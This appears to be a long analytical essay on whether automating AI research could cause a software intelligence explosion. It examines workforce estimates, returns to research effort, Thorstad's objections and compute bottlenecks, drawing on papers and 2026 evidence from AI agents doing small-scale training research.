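*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) estimates fewer workers for the whole world than Epoch AI does for one company. It assumes that each worker produces about 100 tokens per second, twelve times Epoch AI's rate for human thought, and works 160 hours a month. One of its methods also starts from the roughly $90 billion a year that customers pay for AI services, so it counts only workers that someone is already paying for. In *Compute as People*, the newsletter writer caseymilkweed started from prices and chip rental costs, and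 the 8 million figure assumes that every chip runs models all the time.

None of these estimates shows that AI can already do a researcher's whole job. Epoch AI and caseymilkweed count workers only for tasks that AI can already do, and the figure from Chan and colleagues applies only once AI reaches expert level in AI research. But the four estimates are similar in scale despite their very different methods. Even Epoch AI's lower bound of 400,000 is about 40 times the roughly 10,000 people employed at the leading AI laboratories. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, likewise expect automated researchers to outnumber leading human ones by orders of magnitude soon after full automation.

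### Many copies or fast ones

If research output grew in proportion to the number of researchers, 20 million AI researchers working alongside 10,000 people would make U, the ratio of AI research to human research, 2,000. With a doubling time of two years for human researchers alone, the formula for the time left before infinity would then give about 13 hours. That is absurd. Output would grow more slowly than the number of researchers, because they would duplicate one another's work and many steps can't begin until someone has finished the one before.

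A company can avoid some of this waste by running fewer copies at higher speed. To produce a token, chips have to fetch the model's parameters from memory, which takes longer than the arithmetic for a single copy. Operators therefore serve many copies with each fetch. With fewer copies per fetch, each one spends less time waiting for the others and runs faster, but the chip produces fewer tokens in total. Artificial Analysis' *All articles* describes a benchmark based on this tradeoff, which measures the maximum number of AI agents a system can run at once, per megawatt of power, while each agent still meets a set speed.

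Operators can also spread a model over more chips, which then fetch its parameters in parallel. Moonshot recommends at least 64 linked chips for Kimi K3, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks*.

In a simple model, doubling the copies' speed raises research output more than doubling their number. Suppose N copies thinking at v times human speed have a research output of v × N^p, where p is below 1 because copies duplicate work and spend time waiting. If p is one half, 100 million copies at human speed do as much as 10,000 perfectly coordinated researchers. A million copies at 100 times human speed use the same number of tokens but do as much as 100,000 such researchers. With this value of p, making the copies ten times faster increases output if it reduces their number by less than a hundredfold.

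The value of p is only an illustration. Faster thinking also helps less when researchers must wait for experiments. A researcher who thinks 100 times as fast as a person experiences a one-day experiment as a wait of more than three months. Having more researchers is better than having faster ones for trying many unrelated ideas at once, if there are enough computers to test them.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a passage quoted in *Counting AGIs* that the computers used to train a powerful model could run millions of copies of it at 10 to 100 times human speed, on clusters of the size projected for about 2027. Current speeds look lower. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) gives Kimi K3's output as 32.9 tokens per second, about four times the pace of human thought. But if it needed as many tokens as GPT-5 did, it would take between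 50 minutes and more than eight hours to do an hour of human work. Reasoning in fewer tokens would speed up such a system just as much as faster chips would.

### What if the first one is very expensive?

The first human-level researcher might need so much computing power that its owner can run only a few copies. Developers often reach a new level of ability by making models larger and letting them reason for longer, and the best models don't necessarily get cheaper. DeepSeek R1, a near-frontier model released in January 2025, used 37 billion parameters per token, about a third as many as Kimi K3. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* notes that Kimi K3, at $15 per million output tokens, was not priced as a discount model.

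Existing computers would be limited to a small workforce only if each copy were extremely expensive to run. In the worked example, each copy would need 10,000 times as much computing power to reduce the number from 100 million to 10,000, perhaps because the model was ten times larger and used a thousand times as many tokens. A human workday of thought costs $3.60 at Kimi K3's price, so the same workday would cost $36,000 on this system. Even then, the copies would be about as numerous as the people at the leading laboratories.

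The computers used for training also set a minimum for the number of copies. Training takes about three times as many operations per token as running the finished model. Suppose a developer trains a model on 30 trillion tokens in 100 days. The same computers could then produce about 0.9 trillion tokens a day, or 3.75 million human workdays of thought at 240,000 tokens per workday. The size of the model doesn't affect this result, because a larger model needs more computers to train it. The real number would be lower, since chips are less efficient at generating text than at training. Long reasoning would also lower it. If each workday took 8 million tokens, the same computers would support only about 110,000 researchers.

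The cost of running an AI with a given ability has also fallen fast. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. Chan and colleagues cite declines of 9-fold to 900-fold per year, depending on the ability. If those rates applied to a human-level AI researcher, a company that could afford to run 10,000 copies at first could run between 90,000 and 9 million a year later for the same money.

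Part of that decline came from cheaper hardware, and some may have come from thinner profit margins. The price data also end in March 2025, and more recent evidence covers chips instead of abilities. In November 2026, Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing power had grown 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power could run about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier because newer chips have better memory and faster connections. Software also helps. Moonshot reports that a new way of handling long texts lets Kimi K3 write up to 6.3 times faster when working with a million tokens.

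An expensive first system would therefore probably delay a large AI workforce by at most a year or two, unless costs start to fall much more slowly. The delay could still matter, because only a few copies would be available at first to work on reducing the cost of running them.

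## Does research get harder faster than the researchers get faster?

The halving series assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of research. In most fields, each doubling takes more than the last because researchers make the easy discoveries first. If each doubling needs twice as much research as the one before, researchers who have become twice as fast will finish it in the same time, and progress will stay exponential. If it needs more than twice as much, progress will slow even though AI systems do all the work.

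### The growth equation

Chan and colleagues apply a standard equation from the economics of innovation to AI software:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

- A is the level of the technology, such as the density of chips or the efficiency of AI software.
- E is research effort, such as the number of researchers.
- λ (lambda) measures how much more research gets done when more people work at once. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers do twice as much. If it is below 1, they partly duplicate one another's work, which economists call "stepping on toes".
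- β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find as the technology improves. If β is 0, they don't, and a fixed number of researchers can keep up exponential growth forever.

Dividing both sides by A gives the technology's percentage growth rate, E^λ ÷ A^β. This rate stays constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, which means that λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of the technology. The returns to research effort, r, are therefore:

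r = λ ÷ β = growth rate of technology ÷ growth rate of research effort

The second equality holds only when both have settled into steady growth. If r is 3, the technology doubles three times for every doubling of research effort. Eth and Davidson define r using all the research ever done, not the amount done each year, but the two double equally often under steady exponential growth.

Values of r from different papers are not always comparable, because the papers define research effort differently. Some count only researchers, while others also count the researchers' equipment and computing power. The exponent φ in Sandberg's equation is a different quantity from r, and here it equals 1 + λ − β once the researchers improve along with the technology.

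To find how long each doubling takes, suppose first that λ is 1. Total research must then grow by a factor of 2^(1/r) for the technology to double, so each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last. If AI systems do the research and improve in step with the technology, they work twice as fast after each doubling. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last. In the table, D is the length of the first doubling.

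| r | Research needed, relative to the last doubling | Time needed, relative to the last doubling | Time for ten doublings | Time to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.69 | 1.35 | 53 D | never |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 10 D | never |
| 1.2 | 1.78 | 0.89 | 6.3 D | 9.2 D |
| 2 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 3.3 D | 3.4 D |
| no rising difficulty | 1 | 0.5 | 2 D | 2 D |

Ideas get harder to find in every row but the last, yet progress still accelerates whenever r is above 1. An r slightly above 1 makes only a modest difference at first. With r at 1.2, a thousandfold improvement takes a little over six times as long as the first doubling, compared with ten times as long if progress stays steady.

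An r below 1 does not guarantee slow progress either, because the first doubling may be short. Eth and Davidson give an example in which AI systems double the quality of software in their first month. If r is 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software still improves about thirtyfold in ten months before the slowdown becomes severe. If r is 3, the later doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and the whole series of doublings ends in less than three months.

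Overlap between researchers changes these times but not the threshold. For any λ, each doubling takes 2^(λ(1/r − 1)) times as long as the last. If r is 2 and λ is one half, the model reaches infinity after 6.3 D instead of 3.4 D. The overlap could be large. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) cites a review of earlier studies that found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research inputs. AI systems might lose less to overlap than people do, since they can copy themselves and share what they know.

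### Chips

The best-known evidence that ideas are getting harder to find comes from Moore's law. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) added up the relevant research spending of 41 chip companies and equipment makers, then divided it by the average earnings of college-educated workers to get an equivalent number of researchers. This number grew about 6.8% a year between 1971 and 2014, while chip density kept doubling every two years, a continuous growth rate of about 35% a year. Keeping up that pace in 2014 took about 18 times as many researchers as in 1971.

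The same figures are less discouraging for a feedback loop than they sound, because they give an r of 35 ÷ 6.8, or about 5. Research effort doubled roughly every ten years, and chip density doubled five times in each of those periods. Over the whole period, density rose about three-million-fold and the effort needed rose 18-fold, so researchers who had sped up in proportion to density would have far outpaced the growing difficulty of the work.

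Each doubling took only about 14% more research than the one before. Kurzweil's reply to Yudkowsky, that Moore's law would continue at its old pace even with ever faster researchers, would be right only if each doubling took 100% more. With r at 5, each doubling takes 57% as long as the last. If the first takes two years, the series ends after about 4.7 years instead of 4, so the rising difficulty that Bloom and colleagues found delays the infinity by only eight months.

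The result does not depend much on which research spending is counted. The narrowest industry-wide measure in the study rises 8-fold, which implies an r of about 7, and the broadest rises 26-fold, which implies about 4.6. Even the 347-fold growth in Intel's research effort implies about 2.5. Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, and its growth came partly from taking over work that other companies had done. Eth and Davidson cite separate estimates, based on performance per dollar, of about 7 for computing hardware in general and 5 for graphics processors.

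A comment in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* questions the word "harder". After 25 doublings, chips were about 32 million times as dense as at the start, so the next doubling added far more transistors than the first and, unsurprisingly, took more researchers. "Harder" is accurate only if exponential growth is taken as the normal result of constant effort, as it is in many growth models.

An r of 5 is probably too high for a loop in which only the researchers improve. Chip companies spent much of the money on equipment, and AI systems that think faster don't automatically get more equipment. Some of the progress also came from factory workers gaining experience and from larger production runs, but the calculation counts it as the result of research. AI engineers would also have to wait for someone to build the factories. Bloom and colleagues assumed no overlap between researchers' work. With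 some overlap, at a λ of 0.75, the series lasts 5.9 years instead of 4.7.

The result also doesn't carry over to every other field. US research effort has grown by about 4.3% a year since the 1930s, and productivity has grown more slowly, so r for the whole economy is below 1. Chips improved unusually much for each increase in research effort, so r for AI software has to be measured separately.

### AI software

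To estimate r for software, researchers need to know how fast the software has improved and how fast research effort has grown. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho estimated r for five kinds of software. For computer vision, they measured improvement by how much less computation was needed to train a system to a given standard, and effort by how many people published papers in the field. Ho and Whitfill (2025) extended the work to language models in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*.

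| Field | Central estimate of r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess (the Stockfish program) | 0.8 | – |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Language models | 1.9 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | 1.28 to 6.90 |

Most of the central estimates of r are above 1, but most of the intervals include values below it. Chess has the best data, because its ratings give a full record of progress, and it is the only field with a central estimate below 1. For the AI fields, Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of improvement and had to assume that it was constant. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho warn that dividing one growth rate by the other overestimates r, probably by a lot for chess. The estimate for chips was calculated this way, though Moore's law had at least been steady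 for four decades.

Counting papers is a crude way to measure research. Language models use ideas from computer vision, for example, so a count of language papers misses some of the work behind them. Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second method, using OpenAI's records from 2022 to 2025. Each year, the company's staff grew about 2.3-fold, its spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold, and the training efficiency of language models improved about threefold. If compute gets two thirds of the weight, roughly its share of research spending, r is about 0.96. This method leaves out academic research, which probably grew more slowly, so the true value may be higher.

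Chan and colleagues used the paper-based estimates to work out how fast progress would accelerate after full automation. Their averages across computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which give an r of about 1.4. Each doubling of training efficiency then takes 76% as long as the last. Starting from the current rate of one doubling every 4.5 months, progress in the model would become ten times as fast after about 17 months and infinitely fast two months later.

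A λ of 1.40 is hard to believe, though, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the research. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic and hope that the ratio r is more reliable than λ and β separately. With the same r, the tenfold speed-up takes 23 months instead of 17 if λ is 1, and about 44 if λ is one half. On the other hand, the calculation starts at today's pace and leaves out the jump in pace that would come from suddenly adding millions of AI researchers.

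The estimates of r could also be wrong in either direction. Training compute grew rapidly throughout the period, and some software improvements work only at large scale, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from more compute. That would make the estimates too high for a loop that runs on a fixed stock of computers. But the estimates mostly leave out improvements made after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use tools. Eth and Davidson thought that these and other gains in capability might each double r, and their best guess was 1 to 4. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for fixed compute, and gave a software intelligence explosion a 30% to 60% chance under those conditions.

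Economists also have not tested the equation on anything like an explosion, in which research effort and productivity would grow by several powers of ten. They developed it for economies where both grow by a few per cent a year. It sets no limit on how much research can happen at once, so it implies that a large enough workforce could finish any amount of research in five minutes, which is impossible if one discovery has to build on another.

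### Thorstad's objections

*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) makes a broader case against accelerating growth. Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, accepts for the sake of argument that AI might approach human intelligence. He doubts that its intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude above ours.

Thorstad thinks this claim is so extraordinary that it needs extraordinary evidence. Growth that is fast for a while often levels off, as world population growth did, so defenders have to explain why fast growth would last. The growth equation makes the claim less extraordinary, because after full automation progress would speed up or slow down unless r were exactly 1. But the equation doesn't determine how long r would stay above 1, and Thorstad is right that defenders have to argue for that separately.

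Thorstad's main empirical objection is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs, but in the 2000s it led to less than one. Rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Thorstad also cites the 18-fold increase in chip research, and argues that even slowly diminishing returns add up to a large slowdown over many rounds of self-improvement. On this view, replacing people with AI systems wouldn't help, because the easy ideas would be gone for them too.

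The supply of ideas does stay the same, but the number of researchers looking for them changes. The growing difficulty of problems and the growth of the research force both compound over many rounds, so we have to compare the two. Each doubling in chips needed 14% more research than the last, but if researchers improved in step with chips, each doubling would supply 100% more. Chips, Thorstad's own example, are therefore the field where the case for acceleration is strongest. Drugs and crops are better evidence for his view, but progress in those fields does not produce more researchers.

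The same comparison applies to Thorstad's criticism of Bostrom. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom supposed that AI systems had been doubling in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant research effort, and derived an intelligence explosion from that. Thorstad correctly points out that the effort was not constant, but correcting this only changes the total time from 2 D to about 2.3 D. Thorstad's stronger reply is that better hardware does not make a machine proportionally more intelligent.

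Thorstad also worries about bottlenecks. He applies Amdahl's law to the AI system itself, whose slowest parts limit how fast the whole can run. Estimates of r partly address this objection, because they measure the progress researchers made despite the bottlenecks they met. But they can't account for a bottleneck that would appear only at much higher speeds, such as the time needed to train a model.

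Thorstad also argues that physical limits will stop the growth. Transistors are now about ten atoms across, denser circuits are hard to keep cool, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars. Eth and Davidson agree that r must eventually fall to zero, but see no reason why the limit should lie just above human ability. Software could still improve even if chips do not. By early 2025, developers were using nearly 10^26 operations to train the largest models. A brain performs about 10^24 in its first thirty years, so training could become about a hundred times more efficient before it matched the brain. That would be almost seven doublings of efficiency, and more would be possible if future models take more computation to train or if training can become more efficient than the brain.

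Thorstad makes a different objection to Chalmers, who assumed that more intelligent systems would be proportionally better at designing intelligent systems. Chalmers supported this by comparing Turing, who helped invent the computer, with an average person, who would have designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the beginning of the field, when the easy ideas were still available. He adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent but unable to design a computer.

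The estimates of r are better evidence than one comparison. Training efficiency in computer vision doubled about every nine months from 2012 to 2022. That is about thirteen doublings, more than the nine within which progress in Chan and colleagues' model speeds up tenfold. But estimates from past data can't show what r will be after AI systems have found the next several years' worth of ideas.

### Chess ratings and the choice of scale

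Thorstad's remaining objection is that exponential growth in computing has produced only linear growth in performance. He cites a study that found this pattern in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration. If intelligence follows the same pattern, its exponential growth will require computing power to grow much faster than exponentially. Chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times as intelligent.

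Felten drew the same lesson from chess in the second Princeton CITP post. Chess ratings seem to depend on the logarithm of computing power. If a machine's rate of improvement likewise depended on the logarithm of its intelligence, its intelligence at time T would grow only about as fast as T × log T, barely faster than a straight line, and there would be no explosion.

This conclusion depends on the scale, because Elo points track the logarithm of a player's odds. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. If each doubling of computing power added 120 points, it would also double the program's odds against a fixed opponent. If each added 60 points, the odds would double with every two doublings of computing power, which is still exponential growth.

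Neither ratings nor odds measure how much research a machine can do, which is the quantity that matters for the feedback loop. Eth and Davidson avoid the problem by defining a doubling of software as any improvement that helps AI research as much as running twice as many copies would. If a company halves the cost of running its AI researchers, it can run twice as many for the same money, and nobody has to decide whether they have become more intelligent. This kind of loop doesn't need a 33-million-fold increase in intelligence, although some of the extra copies' work would overlap.

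The objection has more force for improvements in training, which most estimates of r for AI measure. More efficient training gives a company a better model, not more copies of the old one. Ho and Whitfill write the effective number of AI researchers as A^c, where A is training efficiency. If c is 1, doubling training efficiency is worth as much as doubling the number of researchers. Thorstad's claim of less-than-proportional gains amounts to saying that c is below 1. Progress then accelerates only if:

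c × r > 1

If r is 1.9, the central estimate for language models, acceleration requires c to be above 0.53. If r is 1.4, the average that Chan and colleagues used, c must be above about 0.7. So an explosion is possible even if gains are somewhat less than proportional. Felten's logarithm would rule out an explosion in the long run, because a logarithm eventually grows more slowly than any positive power of A.

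Thorstad challenged defenders of the singularity to find a plausible measure of performance that grows exponentially. METR's measure of the length of tasks AI systems can complete is one, and it has grown somewhat faster than the compute used to train leading language models. This counters the claim that performance grows only linearly on any plausible measure, but task length is also only one possible scale, and doubling it doesn't necessarily double a system's usefulness for research. Going from one-day to two-day tasks might make a system twice as useful, or much more useful if the important projects all take two days.

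Nobody has a good estimate of c. Ho and Whitfill say there is very little data on whether a researcher who is twice as smart is worth two researchers. c could be well above 1, since even a very large number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace a single outstanding one.

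## Would a fixed stock of computers hold the acceleration back?

AI systems doing research on existing computers would have to share those computers with their own experiments. People can rarely tell by reasoning alone whether a new training method works, so they train a model with it and measure the result. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90% of the compute OpenAI spent on research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to the final training of released models. If the number of researchers grew a thousandfold and the number of computers stayed the same, most of the new researchers might spend their time waiting to run experiments.

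### How far can thinking replace experiments?

Suppose a laboratory's computers can run 100 experiments a month. If every idea needs one experiment of a fixed size, the laboratory tests 100 ideas a month, whether it has a hundred researchers or a million. But if extra researchers can work out in advance which ideas will fail, the same 100 experiments could go to the best 100 of 10,000 ideas, and a larger workforce then keeps raising the pace of progress.

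Economists describe such cases with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Tadepalli used σ for substitution between research tasks and left experiments out of the model. Here it measures how well the labour of researchers, human or AI, can replace computing power for experiments. The standard formula is:

research effort = [γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

K is the compute available for experiments, L is the labour of researchers, and γ (gamma) is the weight of compute. If σ is below 1, research effort cannot exceed a certain limit, however much labour is added. In the table, γ is one half, compute is fixed and only labour increases.

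| σ | Research effort with 1,000 times the labour | With 1,000,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 4.8 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 32 | 1,000 | none |
| 2 | 266 | 250,500 | none |

Researchers at Epoch AI used this formula to argue that a software intelligence explosion would soon end. One study of American factories had estimated σ between labour and machinery at about 0.7. With that value, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress only about six times as fast. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reports that estimates from across the economy imply maximum speed-ups of between 2 and 100 times.

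Forethought gives several reasons to distrust these figures. The estimates usually come from data in which labour per machine varied only about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would multiply it by thousands or millions. They also count additional workers, not smarter or faster ones. Eight AI researchers estimated how fast progress would be if all their colleagues were as good as the best one instead of the median one, and their median guess was six times as fast. Over longer periods, industries also reorganise around whatever has become abundant, which brings σ closer to 1, and fast-thinking AI systems might reorganise their research in days.

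Forethought guesses that σ lies between 0.83 and 1. In that range, a thousandfold increase in labour still speeds up research 10 to 32 times, so the fixed stock of computers would hold progress back only in the later stages. Forethought gives a 10% to 40% chance that software alone could multiply effective training compute by 100,000 in under a year.

The ceilings also depend on γ, the weight on compute, which gets less attention than σ. If researchers are the scarce input today and compute has a weight of one tenth, the factory value of σ allows a 316-fold speed-up instead of a sixfold one. If compute has a weight of two thirds, roughly its share of research spending at OpenAI, the ceiling is less than threefold.

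### What an explosion would require

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put this formula into the growth equation for software. They assume that AI can replace human researchers completely and that better software lets the same computers run proportionally more AI researchers. All the hardware stays fixed. In the notation used above for diminishing returns, where λ measures the gain from more research effort and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find, their conditions for an explosion are:

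| σ | Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| above 1 | λ > β | r is above 1 |
| exactly 1 | (1 − γ) × λ > β | r is above 1/(1 − γ) |
| below 1 | β < 0 | ideas get easier to find |

The last row matters most. When σ is below 1 and labour becomes abundant, research effort levels off at the ceiling set by the computers. From then on, the growth rate of software is a constant divided by A^β, where A is the level of the software. This rate can keep rising only if β is negative, meaning each discovery makes the next improvement easier to find. But in that case a fixed team of human researchers with fixed computers would also have made faster and faster progress, and the explosion wouldn't have needed AI. Whitfill and Wu find this condition "fairly implausible", and the history of chips, crops and drugs supports their view.

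Even σ = 1, which sets no ceiling, makes the test much harder to pass. If compute has a weight of two thirds, r has to be above 3. The estimate of r from OpenAI's staff and spending, which counted both researchers and compute, was 0.96.

### Estimating σ from wages and chip prices

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from what AI companies bought. A company that wants research as cheaply as possible will use more compute when compute becomes cheaper relative to staff, and σ determines how much more:

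ln(research compute ÷ staff) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute)

Suppose the price of compute halves relative to wages. If σ is 1, a company doubles its compute per employee and divides its budget as before. If σ is 0.5, it increases compute per employee by only 41%, so wages take a larger share of the budget. If σ is 2.58, it buys six times as much compute per employee.

Whitfill and Wu have only 27 data points, covering OpenAI from 2016, DeepMind from 2014, Anthropic from 2022 and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. Staff numbers come from PitchBook, a business database, which doesn't separate researchers from other employees. Financial statements provide wages for DeepMind up to 2023 and for OpenAI from 2016 to 2018. Whitfill and Wu filled the gaps from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. For the price of compute, they used the rental rates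 of the chips each company probably had at the time.

They then ran the calculation twice, measuring research compute first in operations and then by how many experiments it could support near the size of the company's largest training runs.

| Data used | σ, counting operations | σ, counting frontier-scale experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
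| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The second method's main estimate of σ is −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the standard error is 0.18, so the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. This implies that researchers can't replace compute at all, whereas the first method implies that they can replace it easily.

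The answers conflict because the price of an operation fell while the price of a frontier-scale experiment rose. Experiments became more expensive because the largest training runs grew faster than chip prices fell. Over the same years, companies spent a growing share of their budgets on compute. If compute is measured in operations, they were shifting towards the input that was getting cheaper, as they would if it could replace the other input. But if it is measured in frontier-scale experiments, its price was rising and companies still spent more on it, which suggests that they couldn't do without it.

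Whitfill and Wu don't settle on one version. If operations were the right measure, adding the size of training runs to the calculation should not have changed the estimate, but it changed it completely. The first version is also less stable than their description of all their checks as "qualitatively similar" suggests. One check gives 0.89, which is below 1, where the ceiling applies, and its standard error of 0.10 means the true value could be on either side of 1.

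The second version has worse data. Whitfill and Wu had one press report on OpenAI's compute in 2024, which gave a ratio of one to three between research and training, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. Their data therefore show no change in the number of frontier-scale experiments a company could run, although they wanted to measure the effect of that number. They warn that this estimate "could be badly wrong". The 90% figure for OpenAI's experiments implies a ratio of nine to one between research and training in the same year. An error of constant size would not affect σ, but nobody knows whether the ratio stayed constant.

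I don't think 27 data points of this quality can show whether σ is above or below 1. The study is more useful for showing that the answer depends on how large experiments have to be.

### How large does an experiment have to be?

When training becomes twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Better software therefore increases both the number of AI researchers and the number of experiments, which are the two inputs to research. If both grow in proportion to the software, the condition for an explosion is again that r is above 1, whatever σ is.

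That no longer works if experiments have to keep up with the best models. The laboratory would use its more efficient methods to train a better model, but useful experiments would then have to be more advanced too, so it could run only as many as before. Eth and Davidson give the example of a laboratory whose best system is a hypothetical GPT-12. Experiments at the level of GPT-3 might take almost no computing power by then but reveal little, and the laboratory might have to train something like a GPT-10 to learn anything.

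Small experiments can be informative. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. If experiments of that size are enough, a laboratory can run a thousand times as many as it could at full size. But as Whitfill and Wu point out, a fixed multiple changes neither σ nor the conditions for an explosion. The number of useful experiments keeps growing only if researchers learn to extrapolate from ever smaller ones, first a thousandth of full size, then a millionth, and so on. AI researchers might manage that, but the success with GPT-4 doesn't show that they would.

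A large AI workforce could also get more out of each experiment. Eth and Davidson suggest that it could find bugs before a run starts, stop the run as soon as the result is clear and compare every result with all the earlier ones. It could also focus on prompting, or on the tools and instructions built around a finished model, which take little compute to test. Forethought notes that, in principle, enough AI researchers could do a neural network's arithmetic in their heads. Labour can therefore replace compute completely in the limit, although this would be an extremely wasteful use of a computer in practice.

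Forethought's best argument that AI progress doesn't need large experiments comes from the past ten years. The largest training runs grew much faster than the world's total stock of AI compute, so there was enough compute for fewer and fewer experiments near that size. If progress had depended on those experiments, it should have slowed down, but it didn't.

However, the growth in training runs may have produced some of that progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Hans Gundlach and others, who found that better algorithms improved training efficiency by about 1.5-fold a year at small scale but 2.5-fold at the frontier. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which brings large gains in big training runs but fairly small gains in small ones. Some methods may therefore be impossible to discover, or pointless to use,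 without more compute.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case:

capability = min(A, T) × T

A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the compute used for training. Suppose T is fixed at 100. Raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A further, even to a million, adds nothing. An AI workforce could invent much better algorithms and still have to wait for larger computers before those algorithms increased capability.

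The same paper gives the best reply. Researchers may have found methods that suit large training runs because they expected ever larger runs and had little reason to look for anything else. With a fixed stock of computers, they would look for methods that get more out of small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. We can't tell how well that search would go from a decade in which compute kept growing.

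### AI researchers on a budget

Some evidence comes from AI systems that did research with limited resources in 2026. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes autoresearch, a program in which an AI agent repeatedly tries changes to the training of a small language model. Of about 700 changes tried overnight, 20 were kept. They cut the time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, by 11%, and they also worked on a model with twice as many layers. So an agent can use small experiments to find improvements that carry over to a larger model. But doubling the layers is a small step compared with the thousandfold gap in OpenAI's predictions for GPT-4.

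METR (2026) compared agents with people on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR estimated from interviews with contributors that each further 1% of improvement cost very roughly $2,500 in human labour. The agents' costs included running the AI and renting chips for its experiments. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their performance roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run.

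Compute probably didn't cause this apparent bottleneck. The agents could spend their budget on more experiments as well as more thinking, and neither helped much beyond that point. They seem to have run out of good ideas they could find. That makes an explosion driven by the agents of July 2026 less likely, but it doesn't show what better researchers could do with the same chips. The agents' curve also comes from a single run, and The Decoder notes that the study tested AI working alone, while in real laboratories people usually direct it.

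Laboratories' choices suggest that AI labour has become worth the compute it uses. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, though nobody outside the company knows how large the share has become. A company chart reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's daily spending on such agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. With a fixed stock of computers, every chip that runs an AI researcher is one fewer for experiments, so this shift can't continue indefinitely.

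Cunningham and colleagues estimated from available data whether AI progress could accelerate without more people or computers. In their model, this requires each extra point on Epoch AI's capabilities index to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, so reaching that threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold productivity gain. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain, which, even if accurate, would be only 9% per point. The calculation is very rough, and they expect the gain per point to be rising, so the result doesn't rule out an acceleration soon.

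A direct test would give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. Because that would be expensive, Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying only the amount of AI labour, or asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. In a METR (2026) note, two of the paper's authors wrote that they did not find the evidence for any proposed bottleneck overwhelming and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

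### When hardware sets the pace again

If σ is below 1 and the number of computers does grow, the hardware trend matters again after AI has taken over the research. Once labour is abundant, research effort grows only as fast as the compute for experiments. The growth equation then gives a simple result for steady growth:

doubling time of software = doubling time of research compute ÷ r

Suppose r is 1. If research compute doubled every seven or eight months, as the world's stock of AI compute did in 2025, software would double every seven or eight months too. If spending stopped rising and compute grew only with performance per dollar, software would eventually double about every 1.7 years. Replacing the human researchers might bring a large one-time jump, up to the ceiling, but growth would then return to exponential, with no finite-time singularity. Growth would be slower still if experiments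 had to grow with the largest training runs.

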